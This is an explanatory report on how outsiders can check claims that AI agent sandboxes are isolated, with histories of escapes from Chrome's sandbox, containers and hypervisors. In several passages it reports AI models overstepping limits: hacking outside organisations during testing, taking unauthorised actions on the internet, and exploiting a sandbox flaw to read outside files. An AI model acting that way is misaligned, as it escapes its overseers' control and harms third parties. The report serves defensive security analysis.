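# Claims about the security of AI agent sandboxes, and how outsiders check them

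## What a claim of isolation says and what could test it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. An agent asked to fix a bug will typically open and edit the project's files, install packages, run the program, and try again if the program still fails. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents that can run on a developer's own computer.

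A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what a program or agent can read, change and reach. According to *Sandbox security*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment has. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for agents, under which each component should have access to only part of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

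Developers sandbox agents partly because agents make mistakes and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent follows hostile instructions in a web page or file it reads. Sandboxes are also convenient, because the agent can work without asking the user before each command, which is the usual safeguard without one. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day pay less attention to what they approve. But a vendor that offers to remove these requests is inviting users to supervise less. Their security then depends more on whether the sandbox does what the vendor says.

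In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own network and university forums, and treats the figure as an informal signal.

An isolation claim is a public statement that a sandbox keeps something in or out. Such claims drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within days of each other that models had broken into outside organisations during testing (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026).

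### Kinds of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles every request a program makes for a file, a network connection or memory. Kinds of isolation differ mainly in whether the sandbox shares a kernel with the host, the machine it runs on.

**Process restrictions** are the lightest kind. The agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host, and the kernel refuses some of their requests. Apple's macOS provides Seatbelt for this, and Linux has several mechanisms, including Landlock and a tool called bubblewrap. The processes share the host's kernel and usually much of its file system. For example, Anthropic documented in May 2026 that Claude Code's sandboxed commands could, by default, write only to the working directory but read nearly the whole computer. The main attraction is low overhead. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that containers and virtual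 machines require extra privileges and image management, and start more slowly.

**Containers** go further by giving a group of processes its own isolated view of files, processes and network, but they still use the host's kernel. They share its networking code, file caches and memory management, as shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains, so a single flaw in how the kernel reads network packets affects every container on the machine. Some products reduce this exposure. gVisor, for example, places a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, at what *Tracekit Box* (2026) calls a measurable cost.

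A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs it and keeps it apart from the host and from other virtual machines. The virtual machine still shares the physical hardware, the hypervisor, and any folder or device the operator connects. An attacker inside has to get through the hypervisor before reaching the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options.

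**Small virtual machines**, or microVMs, keep the separate kernel and drop most of the simulated hardware. Each simulated device is code that accepts input from inside the sandbox, so fewer devices leave less to attack. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for this purpose, simulates only a few devices and starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds. Amazon Web Services uses it to run customers' code. Docker, best known for containers, now gives each agent its own microVM.

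The order is only a rule of thumb. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs, but declines to rank Seatbelt against them, because it shares the kernel but enforces its policy inside the kernel. He adds that implementation matters as much as design, so a badly built virtual machine may protect less than a careful set of process restrictions.

Network access needs a separate control, commonly a network allowlist, which lists the outside destinations that a sandbox lets its contents contact. Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The "south" boundary protects the host from the agent. The "north" boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from being sent away, and protects outsiders from the agent. A product can be strong on one boundary and open on the other. For example, E2B, which rents out sandboxes, tells customers that its sandbox isolates an agent from their machine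 but can reach the open internet by default.

A weakness in either file or network isolation can undermine the other. Anthropic argued in *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, that an agent with free network access could send out private keys, while an agent with free file access could regain network access. An allowlist is also only as safe as its entries. Anthropic cautions that its built-in filter does not examine encrypted traffic, and that allowing a broad domain can let data escape.

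### Escape, misconfiguration and scope gap

Public statements often use "escape" or "breach" for any event in which an agent accesses something it should not. Three different kinds of fault can cause such an event.

An escape crosses a sandbox's boundary by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox or in something it depends on. For example, a flaw in runc, which many systems use to start containers, let a specially made container reach the host's files until runc's maintainers patched it (Rashidi, 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*).

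A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves open a path the operator believed was closed. In the security tests that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, the instructions to its model Claude described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup connected the test environment to the real internet. Claude could reach the internet without exploiting a flaw in any isolation software.

A scope gap is something the sandbox was never built to stop, although users may think it does. For example, Docker's *Isolation layers* states that when a user shares a project folder with an agent in a microVM in the ordinary way, there is no boundary between the agent's edits and the files on the user's machine. The hypervisor is working as designed, but a customer who has heard only that "each agent runs in its own microVM" could be surprised. Docker advises users to review changed files as they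 would a contribution from an untrusted stranger.

The label determines who has to act. The maker patches a flaw, the operator corrects a setting, and a scope gap calls for clearer documentation or a different product. Vendors and researchers do not always agree on the label. AWS sells a service that runs code for AI agents and has a network setting named "Sandbox". AWS originally advertised this setting as "complete isolation with no external access", according to the security company BeyondTrust (2026). In March 2026 BeyondTrust reported that lookups of internet names still left the sandbox and could carry data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS called this intended functionality and revised its documentation. The advertised claim was wrong whether the original behaviour is called a flaw or a scope gap. BeyondTrust added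 that AWS had closed the channel by 22 April. A May 2026 version of the AWS documentation describes the setting as giving limited external access to AWS's own services.

### Security boundaries, threat models and the model's behaviour

A security boundary is a separation that a vendor has decided in advance to defend, so a way across it counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft publishes a list of these boundaries for Windows. When an outsider reports a problem, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal of a listed boundary or security feature and whether it is severe enough. By default, it issues a security update only if both answers are yes. The list includes virtual machines but not Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel and which Microsoft names among the components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. A reader can therefore learn more about a product's isolation from what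 the vendor has promised to fix than from the product's name.

A threat model lists the attackers, abilities and starting conditions that a defence is meant to withstand. The one Prasakis wrote for SideKernel, his own sandbox, treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it has full privileges inside the sandbox. He calls it "immaterial" whether hostile instructions or the model's own error turned the agent against the user. A sandbox designed only to catch accidents would need a much weaker threat model, and a successful attack on it might not contradict anything its maker had promised.

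This approach also separates the strength of a sandbox from how likely a model is to test it. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage where nothing constrains its actions, and that an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. Similarly, the organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, accepted attacks on coding agents but excluded tricks that changed only what a model wrote and crossed no security boundary.

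Two incidents show why an observer needs to separate how a model behaves from how well its sandbox contains it. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the result is evidence about the model and not of a weak sandbox. In another case, an outside partner saw a later model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. That incident is evidence about both the model and the sandbox. Even a thousand runs in which a model never tried the boundary would have revealed neither the internet access nor the flaw.

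### Where claims reach the public

Product documentation is usually the most specific source. Docker lists its exceptions there, and AWS narrowed its wording there. Companies can change it at any time, so a reader who wants to hold a vendor to specific wording needs a dated copy. Launch posts are broader and written to persuade, but they preserve what the company wanted customers to believe at the time. System cards, the reports AI companies publish alongside new models, focus on the model's behaviour and may include only a single sentence about a sandbox problem, as with the Mythos 5.1 finding.

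Security advisories are narrower, each describing a particular flaw, the affected versions and the fix, often with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many advisories come out of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Some finders also earn money through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports within a stated scope. These systems record only what someone has agreed to call a vulnerability. According to the practitioner's blog haitmg.pl, the AWS behaviour received no CVE because it was classed as documented. The absence of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that a claim held.

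An incident report can give outsiders a timeline to compare with other accounts, though the company that writes it chooses what to include. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it began reviewing test transcripts on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

For an audit certificate, an outside evaluator checks a product against a written specification. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, this document is called a security target. Microsoft (2025) published a 251-page security target that sets out threats, assumptions about secure use, and security objectives. A buyer who reads only the certificate will miss the assumptions, and the evaluation does not cover use outside them.

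### Turning a claim into statements that someone can check

Suppose a company writes that its agent "runs in an isolated environment with no internet access". This sounds definite. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, which describes a service that runs code on the company's servers, makes a similar claim. It says that internet access is "Completely disabled for security" and that the container has "Full isolation from host system and other containers".

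*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a template for making such sentences testable. It requires the writer to identify the sandbox, the assumptions, the measurement procedure, the property observed, the tests run and the remaining uncertainty. For a reader of product claims, six plainer questions cover most of these points.

A claim of isolation may cover only some of what an agent runs. Anthropic's guarantee applies to its own container. If a developer also gives Claude a tool that runs commands elsewhere, those commands run in an environment the developer controls. On a desktop, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but file tools and some helper programs run outside it.

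A claim of isolation needs to specify whom it holds against and in which configuration. Similar products differ most in configuration. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a cloud version of Codex that has network access while it installs software and then goes offline by default, unless the user enables access. In agent sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers, outbound access is on by default. Under default settings, "OpenAI's sandbox has no internet access" would therefore be true of the cloud version of Codex only after installation, and false of the hosted sandboxes. Even a correct setting may not take effect. In May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox could not start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox.

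The remaining questions concern exceptions, testers and dates. The table applies all six to an invented product.

| Question | A statement that someone could check |
|---|---|
| What is contained? | Every process that the agent starts, helper programs included, runs inside one virtual machine. |
| Against whom? | The limits hold even if the agent follows hostile instructions and has full privileges inside the machine. |
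| In which configuration? | Network access is off by default, during setup as well as during the task. |
| With which exceptions? | No traffic leaves the machine, name lookups included, except to the company's own model service. |
| Tested by whom? | A named outside firm spent ten days trying to make other connections and published its methods. |
| As of when? | The firm tested version 4.2 in October 2026. |

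An outsider could now refute the first statement by finding a single helper program on the host, or the fourth by making a single connection to an unlisted destination. Some of this checking is easy. For example, OpenAI gives Codex users a command that runs a program of their choice under the local sandbox, so they can see what the sandbox blocks.

A claim that a sandbox is isolated is harder to test than a claim that it has no internet access. A tester can try a list of connections and report that all of them failed, but nobody can list every flaw that a kernel or hypervisor might contain. Singh and colleagues warn against treating evidence from a bounded experiment as a guarantee about deployment. Ten days without an escape show only that the attempts those testers made in that time failed. Confidence beyond that has to come from the sandbox's design, the record of past flaws and how much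 effort capable attackers have already spent trying to break it.

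## The Chrome browser sandbox: a claim tested in public since 2008

Few sandboxes have been deliberately attacked as much as the one in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome has had its sandbox since its release in 2008, and Google has paid outsiders for reports of flaws since 2010. A web page is partly a program written by a stranger, and Chrome has to run it on the user's own computer. Makers of coding agents face a similar problem.

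### What Chrome promises

Chrome divides its work among several processes. A renderer process turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, and a more trusted browser process supervises it. Chrome gives the renderer almost no direct access to the computer because it handles the most hostile material. The renderer gets nearly everything it needs through the browser process.

Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source project whose developers set out the sandbox's security goals in a design document for the Windows version. They write that it is nearly impossible to reason about the combined behaviour of so large a program. They want the sandbox to provide "hard guarantees" about what code can do, whatever its inputs. Code inside should not be able to make lasting changes to the computer or read confidential information. The document still had this wording in March 2026.

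The guarantee depends on Windows, which enforces the restrictions. Chrome configures each renderer to run with almost no access rights, on a separate invisible desktop and at the lowest Windows trust level. The developers name two main ways this could fail. A bug in Windows could let code past the restrictions, or other software, particularly antivirus programs, could insert its own code into the sandboxed process and open a path out. Both are outside Chrome's control, but either could still let an attacker take over a user's computer.

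Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that the attacker already runs code of their choice inside the renderer. Prasakis made much the same assumption about the agent in SideKernel. Chrome therefore promises that an attacker who has used a hostile page to take over its renderer should still not control the computer, but not that such a takeover is impossible.

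### Which failures count

Google's developers rate each flaw by what an attacker gains and what the attacker needs beforehand. The table lists the ratings most relevant to the sandbox, taken from Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*.

| What the attacker gains | Rating | Target for getting a fix to all users |
|---|---|---|
| Code running outside the sandbox, starting from an ordinary web page | Critical | Under 30 days |
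| Code running outside the sandbox, starting from a renderer the attacker already controls | High | Under 60 days |
| Code running inside the sandbox only | High | Under 60 days |
| A less effective sandbox | Low | No fixed target |

If someone is already exploiting a flaw, Google aims to fix it within seven days whatever its rating.

An attack that starts from a web page and ends outside the sandbox, which security researchers call a full chain, usually combines several flaws. The chain is Critical, but each flaw in it gets a lower rating. A reader who searches Chrome's release notes only for "Critical" will therefore miss many sandbox escapes.

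Organisations can also rate the same vulnerability very differently. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14095*, a security company's copy of a public vulnerability record, describes a potential escape from a compromised renderer. Chrome's team rated the vulnerability Low, but the record lists a critical score of 9.6 on CVSS, a general scale for scoring vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Anyone comparing Chrome with another sandbox by severity labels would need to check that both makers use the labels the same way.

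### What Google pays for an escape

Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program FAQ* defines a sandbox escape broadly, as a bug that lets hostile code run in an unsandboxed process or get around the sandbox's protections. The reward depends mainly on how much the finder can demonstrate. Under the rates Google announced in October, a basic memory flaw earns $2,000, and one that lets an attacker control what Chrome writes into memory earns up to $20,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*).

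A full chain can earn $250,000. The 2026 rules limit Google to four such awards a year, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026). Google pays most of that premium for proof that an attack works from start to finish.

Google paid a researcher known as Micky $250,000 in 2025 for a sandbox escape, CVE-2025-4609. Micky reported it on 22 April and Google patched it in mid-May, according to Kovacs's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. Google published the details later. Micky's demonstration escaped the sandbox in 70–80% of attempts. Google rated the flaw's severity as High, even though it paid the programme's maximum reward for it.

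In October 2026 the security company XBOW announced another $250,000 award, the first for a full exploit chain under that year's rules. Taiwan's Central News Agency carried the company's press release as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (中央社, 2026). The attack combined three previously unknown flaws, and one researcher and XBOW's AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, built it in six days with about $40,000 of computing. XBOW's chief executive said such chains used to take months.

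XBOW sells automated security testing, so publicizing the low cost also advertises its product. Google's engineers reproduced the attack before paying, so the escape itself is not in doubt. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW says nobody used them against Chrome users.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, but this covers all its products, and Chrome accounts for only part of it. Someone who finds a sandbox escape can also sell it to a government or a spyware company, or use it themselves, so the reward programme reveals only the flaws that people choose to report.

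### Contests, deadlines and release notes

The Pwn2Own contest began in 2007. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors. Contestants attack fully updated products in front of the organisers, within a time limit, using flaws unknown to the vendor. The vendor then normally has 90 days to release a fix before the organisers publish details. Early contests targeted browsers, and later ones added hypervisors and coding agents.

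The rules of a contest affect how much a vendor learns from it. Google withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own in 2012 because contestants could win without giving vendors every flaw they had used. It ran its own contest, Pwnium, which required contestants to hand over the whole exploit. According to Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012), one of the two winners needed six bugs to get out of Chrome's sandbox, and Google blocked both attacks within 24 hours of seeing them.

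On the first day of the Berlin contest in 2026, the organisers paid $523,000 for 24 zero-days, flaws the makers had not known about. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists an escape from a Microsoft product's sandbox among the successes, and records that one contestant could not get an exploit of OpenAI's Codex working in the time allowed. That failure is weak evidence that Codex's sandbox is secure, since the same exploit might have worked an hour later. A success is much stronger evidence of a flaw, because the organisers watch the attack and the vendor receives the details.

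Project Zero, a team of Google researchers founded in 2014, looks for security flaws in products from Google and other companies. It gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven days if attackers are already using it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero usually publishes the technical details anyway. If the vendor meets it, the team waits until 30 days after the fix to publish them, so that users have time to update.

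In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing its reports early. Within about a week of telling a vendor about a flaw, it now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but not the technical details. The team mainly wanted to help companies that build on other companies' software and often learn late that they need a fix. The change also helps outsiders check security claims, because they can see that a product has an unresolved report against it months earlier than before.

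Chrome's release notes are the most regular public record. Each entry gives a flaw's severity rating, its CVE number, who reported it and when, and often the reward. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (September 2026) covers 230 security fixes. One outside researcher earned $2,500 for a flaw rated Critical, and Google's own staff or tools found several other Critical flaws. Google normally withholds the details until most users have updated. When it knows that attackers are using a flaw, it says so in the notes.

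### CVE-2025-2783: an escape found in real attacks

In mid-March 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections that began when people clicked a link in a personalised email and the page opened in Chrome. The targets included Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers could escape Chrome's sandbox, and reported this to Google on 20 March.

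Google released a fix for Windows on 25 March, five days after the report and within its seven-day target. In the release note, Google rated the flaw High, credited two Kaspersky researchers and said it knew of reports of an exploit in use. Kaspersky published an account of the attacks the same day but withheld the technical details until 27 October, when it traced the attackers' tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly known as Hacking Team.

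After Google's fix, Mozilla's Firefox developers checked their own code without waiting for the details. They found a similar pattern, which could also have let an attacker out of Firefox's sandbox on Windows. Mozilla catalogued it as CVE-2025-2857 and released a fix on 27 March, so one report led to fixes in two browsers within a week.

Disclosure worked quickly here, but only after the attacks had begun. Nobody had found the flaw through the bounty programme or the contests before then. Kaspersky never obtained the other exploit in the chain, which would have given the attackers control of the renderer. Fixing the escape broke the attack Kaspersky had seen, but the missing exploit may have remained usable with a different escape.

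### What the yearly counts can show

The security news site BleepingComputer counted ten Chrome zero-days in 2024 and eight in 2025. The 2024 figure includes flaws that contestants demonstrated at Pwn2Own as well as those exploited in real attacks. By June 2026 Google had patched the fifth exploited Chrome flaw of that year, according to Feedbagel's *Google Patches Fifth Chrome Zero-Day of 2026 with CVE-2026-11645 Fix* (2026).

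Many of the flaws in these counts were not failures of the sandbox, though the numbers are often quoted as if they all were. The June flaw, for example, let an attacker run code inside the sandbox but would not, on its own, have let them out. Feedbagel adds that attackers may have combined it with a separate escape. Four of the eight flaws in 2025 were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and on their own they too would normally have left an attacker inside the sandbox.

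Anyone using the counts to judge the sandbox would first have to separate out the escapes. The total would still include only attacks that somebody noticed, and spyware companies try hard to avoid notice. A rise from one year to the next could mean more attacks or better detection. The counts also don't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

The counts show that attackers had a working sandbox escape for an up-to-date Chrome in at least one recent year, so the "hard guarantees" cannot be literally true of the product as shipped.

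### How AI changed the search in 2026

In early 2026 Google built a system of AI agents that searched Chrome's code for vulnerabilities. One of the flaws it found was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Outsiders were using AI too, and by March Chrome's team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

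Google first responded by paying less for each report. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes spring 2026 changes that cut the base reward for memory flaws to $500, and researchers noted that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their earlier size. Google said AI had made long write-ups effortless, so it would prioritise short reports that proved a bug existed. It kept the $250,000 maximum for a full chain. In October it raised the base reward to $2,000 and, as Gangwar notes, applied the new rates to pending reports submitted after 30 April.

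Some of the pressure came from the time needed to read reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, another reward programme, temporarily stopped accepting new reports because of AI-assisted submissions, according to SecurityWeek. Google estimates that a person used to need 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes more, to assess each report. Google now automates much of that work. AI also drafts fixes for most vulnerabilities, and developers review them.

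Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Only some of those bugs concerned the sandbox.

Faster discovery makes slow updates more dangerous. Chrome's code is public, so an attacker can study a fix during the weeks it typically took to reach most users. Google is moving to a major version every two weeks with weekly security updates, and is testing two security updates a week. The 30-day and 60-day targets in the severity guidelines look slow by comparison. An update doesn't protect users until they restart the browser, so Google is also working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

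Google's bug-hunting agents, which check Chrome's sandbox, need a sandbox of their own. Google says they run on locked-down machines without general internet access, behind strict network allowlists, and cannot modify the local system. AI companies make similar isolation claims. Google's post cites no outside test of this one, and the agents' sandbox has a much weaker public record than Chrome's.

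### Do many escapes mean a weak sandbox?

People still find ways across the boundary after 18 years, which could reasonably be seen as a sign that it is a poor one. Google replies that an increase in bugs found and fixed "is not a sign of failure", because each fix leaves attackers with one less way in. Google has an interest in that reading, but the 2026 figures partly support it. Better searching found flaws that had been there for some time, and Chrome probably did not become many times less secure between one version and the next.

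The same evidence is uncomfortable for Google, however. The 13-year-old escape went unfixed through years of rewards, contests and internal review. Anyone who took the absence of a report as evidence of safety during that time would have been wrong about that part of the code. If a better search can find so much so quickly, the earlier, shorter lists of flaws mostly reflected how hard people had looked. The reply also assumes that Google removes flaws faster than its developers add them, which a count of fixes cannot establish.

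More useful questions are who finds escapes first, how much they cost and how quickly the maker fixes them. The record on who finds them first is mixed. The researcher Micky found CVE-2025-4609, but attackers were already using CVE-2025-2783. XBOW's $40,000 suggests that attacks are getting cheaper, though one success by a specialist firm does not establish a typical cost. Google does best on repair. It fixed CVE-2025-2783 in five days and CVE-2025-4609 in about three weeks.

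Chrome's record therefore supports a narrower claim than its design document makes. Escaping an up-to-date Chrome sandbox takes skill and usually several flaws, and Google tends to fix an escape within days or weeks of learning about it. A newer sandbox with no published escapes may be stronger than Chrome's, but its clean record is little evidence of that unless people have searched it for flaws about as thoroughly.

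## Containers and virtual machines: which boundaries vendors defend

Most companies that sell agent sandboxes build them on containers or virtual machines that other people maintain, and these have public records going back more than ten years. Several makers of this underlying software openly warn against relying on an ordinary container to hold hostile code, but most will defend a virtual machine as a security boundary.

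### What the makers have said

In June 2014, shortly after Docker released version 1.0 of its container software, someone published a working escape from an earlier version. Docker replied that the new version blocked it. The company added that it did not claim its default setup could contain untrusted programs running as root, the account with full administrative rights. Docker gives each coding agent a microVM, which suggests it still doubts that containers alone can contain such programs.

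Google released gVisor in May 2018 for people who wanted to run untrusted code in containers, and gVisor's developers tell users that containers are not a sandbox. AWS released Firecracker six months later. According to its design documents, AWS treats the code in a virtual machine as malicious from the moment the machine starts. AWS also runs Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. In a 2020 paper, AWS engineers wrote that they first built Lambda using containers to separate each customer's programs from one another and virtual machines to separate the customers.

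Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. Since at least 2022, its documentation has described containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines. In November 2025, Google announced Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running AI agents inside gVisor or lightweight virtual machines. The same month, AWS responded to new flaws in runc by writing that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to isolate customers from each other.

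Microsoft's list of defended boundaries includes containers that run inside a virtual machine, but not Windows Server Containers. In 2020 Daniel Prizmant of the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a way to escape a Windows Server Container, and Microsoft at first declined to call it a vulnerability. By 2021, after Google had also raised the matter, Microsoft agreed that an escape counts as a vulnerability if the attacker starts without administrator rights inside the container. A product description is unlikely to mention this condition.

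A vendor can fix flaws in a boundary that it doesn't rely on. The maintainers of runc, a container runtime, treat a container escape as a vulnerability, publish a CVE and release a fix. AWS installs those fixes, but it designs its services so that customers should stay separated even when a fix is missing.

The advice to prefer virtual machines is credible even though it benefits companies that sell them. AWS, Google and Microsoft also sell container services, so they have little to gain from disparaging containers.

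### The container record

Docker, Kubernetes and most other container systems depend on runc, so a flaw in it affects many products, and each maker has to deliver the fix separately.

In early 2019 Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski reported a flaw in runc that let a hostile container take over its host as root. Aleksa Sarai, a runc maintainer at the Linux company SUSE, announced it on 11 February. The maintainers had warned vendors privately, so Docker released a fixed version the same day, and AWS and Google published guidance for their customers. Sarai planned to hold back the exploit code for another week to give people time to update, but others published working exploits within days.

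Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, a service that runs customers' containers, went without that fix for more than two years. When Yuval Avrahami of Palo Alto Networks examined the service in 2021, it still ran a version of runc from October 2016. He showed that an attacker could use the known flaw as a first step towards taking over machines that ran other customers' containers. Microsoft repaired the service before Palo Alto Networks published the finding that September, and said it had found no unauthorised access to customer data.

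The second round was announced on 31 January 2024. Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk had found one flaw in runc and three in BuildKit, a Docker tool for building containers. The flaws could let a hostile container, or a hostile recipe for building one, reach the host's files. The maintainers of both tools released fixes the same day, and Docker fixed its desktop product a day later.

Sarai announced three more runc escapes on 5 November 2025, again with fixed versions ready. The credited finders included Lei Wang, Li Fubang and Tõnis Tiigi, who works at Docker. Two of the three flaws affected every earlier version of runc, so the 2019 and 2024 fixes had not removed them. AWS made its statement about containers in response to these flaws. It could tell customers that the flaws created no risk between accounts because it had never used runc to separate accounts.

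Like the flaws in runc, a flaw in the shared kernel can let a process escape its container. The public catalogue lists kernel flaws under Linux, with no mention of the container product, so someone who judges the product by its own list of CVEs will miss most escapes of this kind. In 2022 Google reported on a programme that rewarded people for breaking into its hosted Kubernetes service. Everything in the service was eligible, but every successful entry until then had escaped a container through a kernel flaw, according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*.

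### The hypervisor record

On 13 May 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw that could let someone with administrative rights in a virtual machine run code on the host. The flaw had been present since 2004 in the simulated floppy disk drive of QEMU, a program that simulates hardware for virtual machines.

Geffner had told the affected projects and Linux distributors on 30 April, so several of them had fixes ready two weeks later. CrowdStrike knew of no attacks. VMware's products and Microsoft's Hyper-V did not use the vulnerable code, and AWS said its customers were not at risk. Many virtual machines still had a simulated floppy drive in 2015, though few people needed one. Firecracker removes much of this kind of risk by simulating only a few devices.

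The VMware flaws of March 2025 were more serious, because attackers found and used them before fixes were available. The three flaws affected ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres. An attacker with administrative rights in one virtual machine could combine them to take over the host. Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported the flaws to VMware's owner, Broadcom, which released fixes on 4 March. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to install the fixes. Two days after the release, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, still counted about 37,000 exposed servers without them.

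In January 2026 the security company Huntress described an intrusion in which the attackers had probably used the same three flaws. Traces in the attackers' tools suggested that someone was already developing the tools in February 2024. If so, attackers may have been able to escape from virtual machines on fully updated ESXi for a year before its users heard of the flaws.

On 16 May 2025, at Pwn2Own Berlin, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs escaped from ESXi and earned $150,000. It was the first successful attack on ESXi in the contest's history, and a second team succeeded the next day. Broadcom released fixes on 15 July, within the 90 days the contest usually allows vendors.

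#### Januscape and the flaws around it

KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor. Google Cloud and Android depend on it, and Firecracker runs on it. In July 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a KVM flaw that had been in the kernel since August 2010. Kim described it as the first publicly known escape to work on both Intel and AMD processors, according to The Hacker News (2026).

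Kim's public demonstration only crashes the host, but that also stops every other virtual machine on it. He says an unreleased version runs code on the host as root. This claim has good support, because Google paid him $250,000, the amount for a full escape, after he entered the exploit in its reward programme for KVM, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Shortly after the disclosure, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known use of the vulnerability in real attacks.

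An attacker needs root inside the virtual machine, which a customer who rents one normally has. The host must also allow nested virtualization, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their own. Operators who could not yet install the fix could protect themselves by turning nested virtualization off. The description "runs in a virtual machine on KVM" could therefore apply to both an exposed host and a safe one, even if both had the same kernel.

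Kim published escapes from KVM in June, July and August. The June escape affected Arm processors. The August one, Zapscape, again required nested virtualization. According to The Hacker News (2026), Kim reported it on 11 July, the kernel's developers merged a fix ten days later, and he disclosed it on 6 August. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, still listed most of its releases as vulnerable that day.

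The VENOM and Januscape flaws each remained for more than a decade in widely used code that anyone could read. Virtual machines are still a stronger boundary than containers, but searching for flaws in them has also become more productive. In September, for example, InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) covered a test in which AI agents escaped from virtual machines several times.

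### What the standing rewards pay for

Google and Microsoft both run permanent programmes that pay for attacks on these boundaries. Google has one for the Linux kernel, which containers share, and another for KVM.

| Programme | What the entrant must break | Reward | Does an already known flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF (Google) | The Linux kernel, starting from an ordinary user's rights | Up to $133,337 | Yes |
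| kvmCTF (Google) | KVM, starting inside a virtual machine | $10,000 to $250,000 | No |
| Hyper-V bounty (Microsoft) | Hyper-V, the host or another virtual machine, starting inside one | $5,000 to $250,000 | No |

Google (2023) stated the maximum kernelCTF reward when it started the programme under that name. A separate programme covers flaws in the software around the kernel, such as the program that starts containers.

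Google's kernelCTF rules set a base reward of $21,337 for breaking the latest long-term version of the kernel. They add $10,000 if the attack works at least 90% of the time, $20,000 if it works with less of the kernel exposed, and $20,000 if the flaw is a zero-day. Breaking the kernel setup that Google uses for its hosted Kubernetes service can add $21,000. The total is $92,337, the amount Google paid Nebula Security in 2026 for a container escape called GhostLock, according to SecurityWeek.

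Google also designed the rules so that it does not learn of an unfixed flaw before other Linux users. An entrant with a zero-day first submits proof that the attack worked and a digital fingerprint of the exploit file. The entrant then reports the flaw to the kernel's developers within seven days and gives Google the details only once a fix is public.

The entrant must eventually publish the exploit to get paid. Google recommends waiting until 30 days after the flaw becomes public. Outsiders can then study real attacks instead of relying on a vendor's summary. Attackers can study them too, which increases the risk for anyone who takes longer than 30 days to update.

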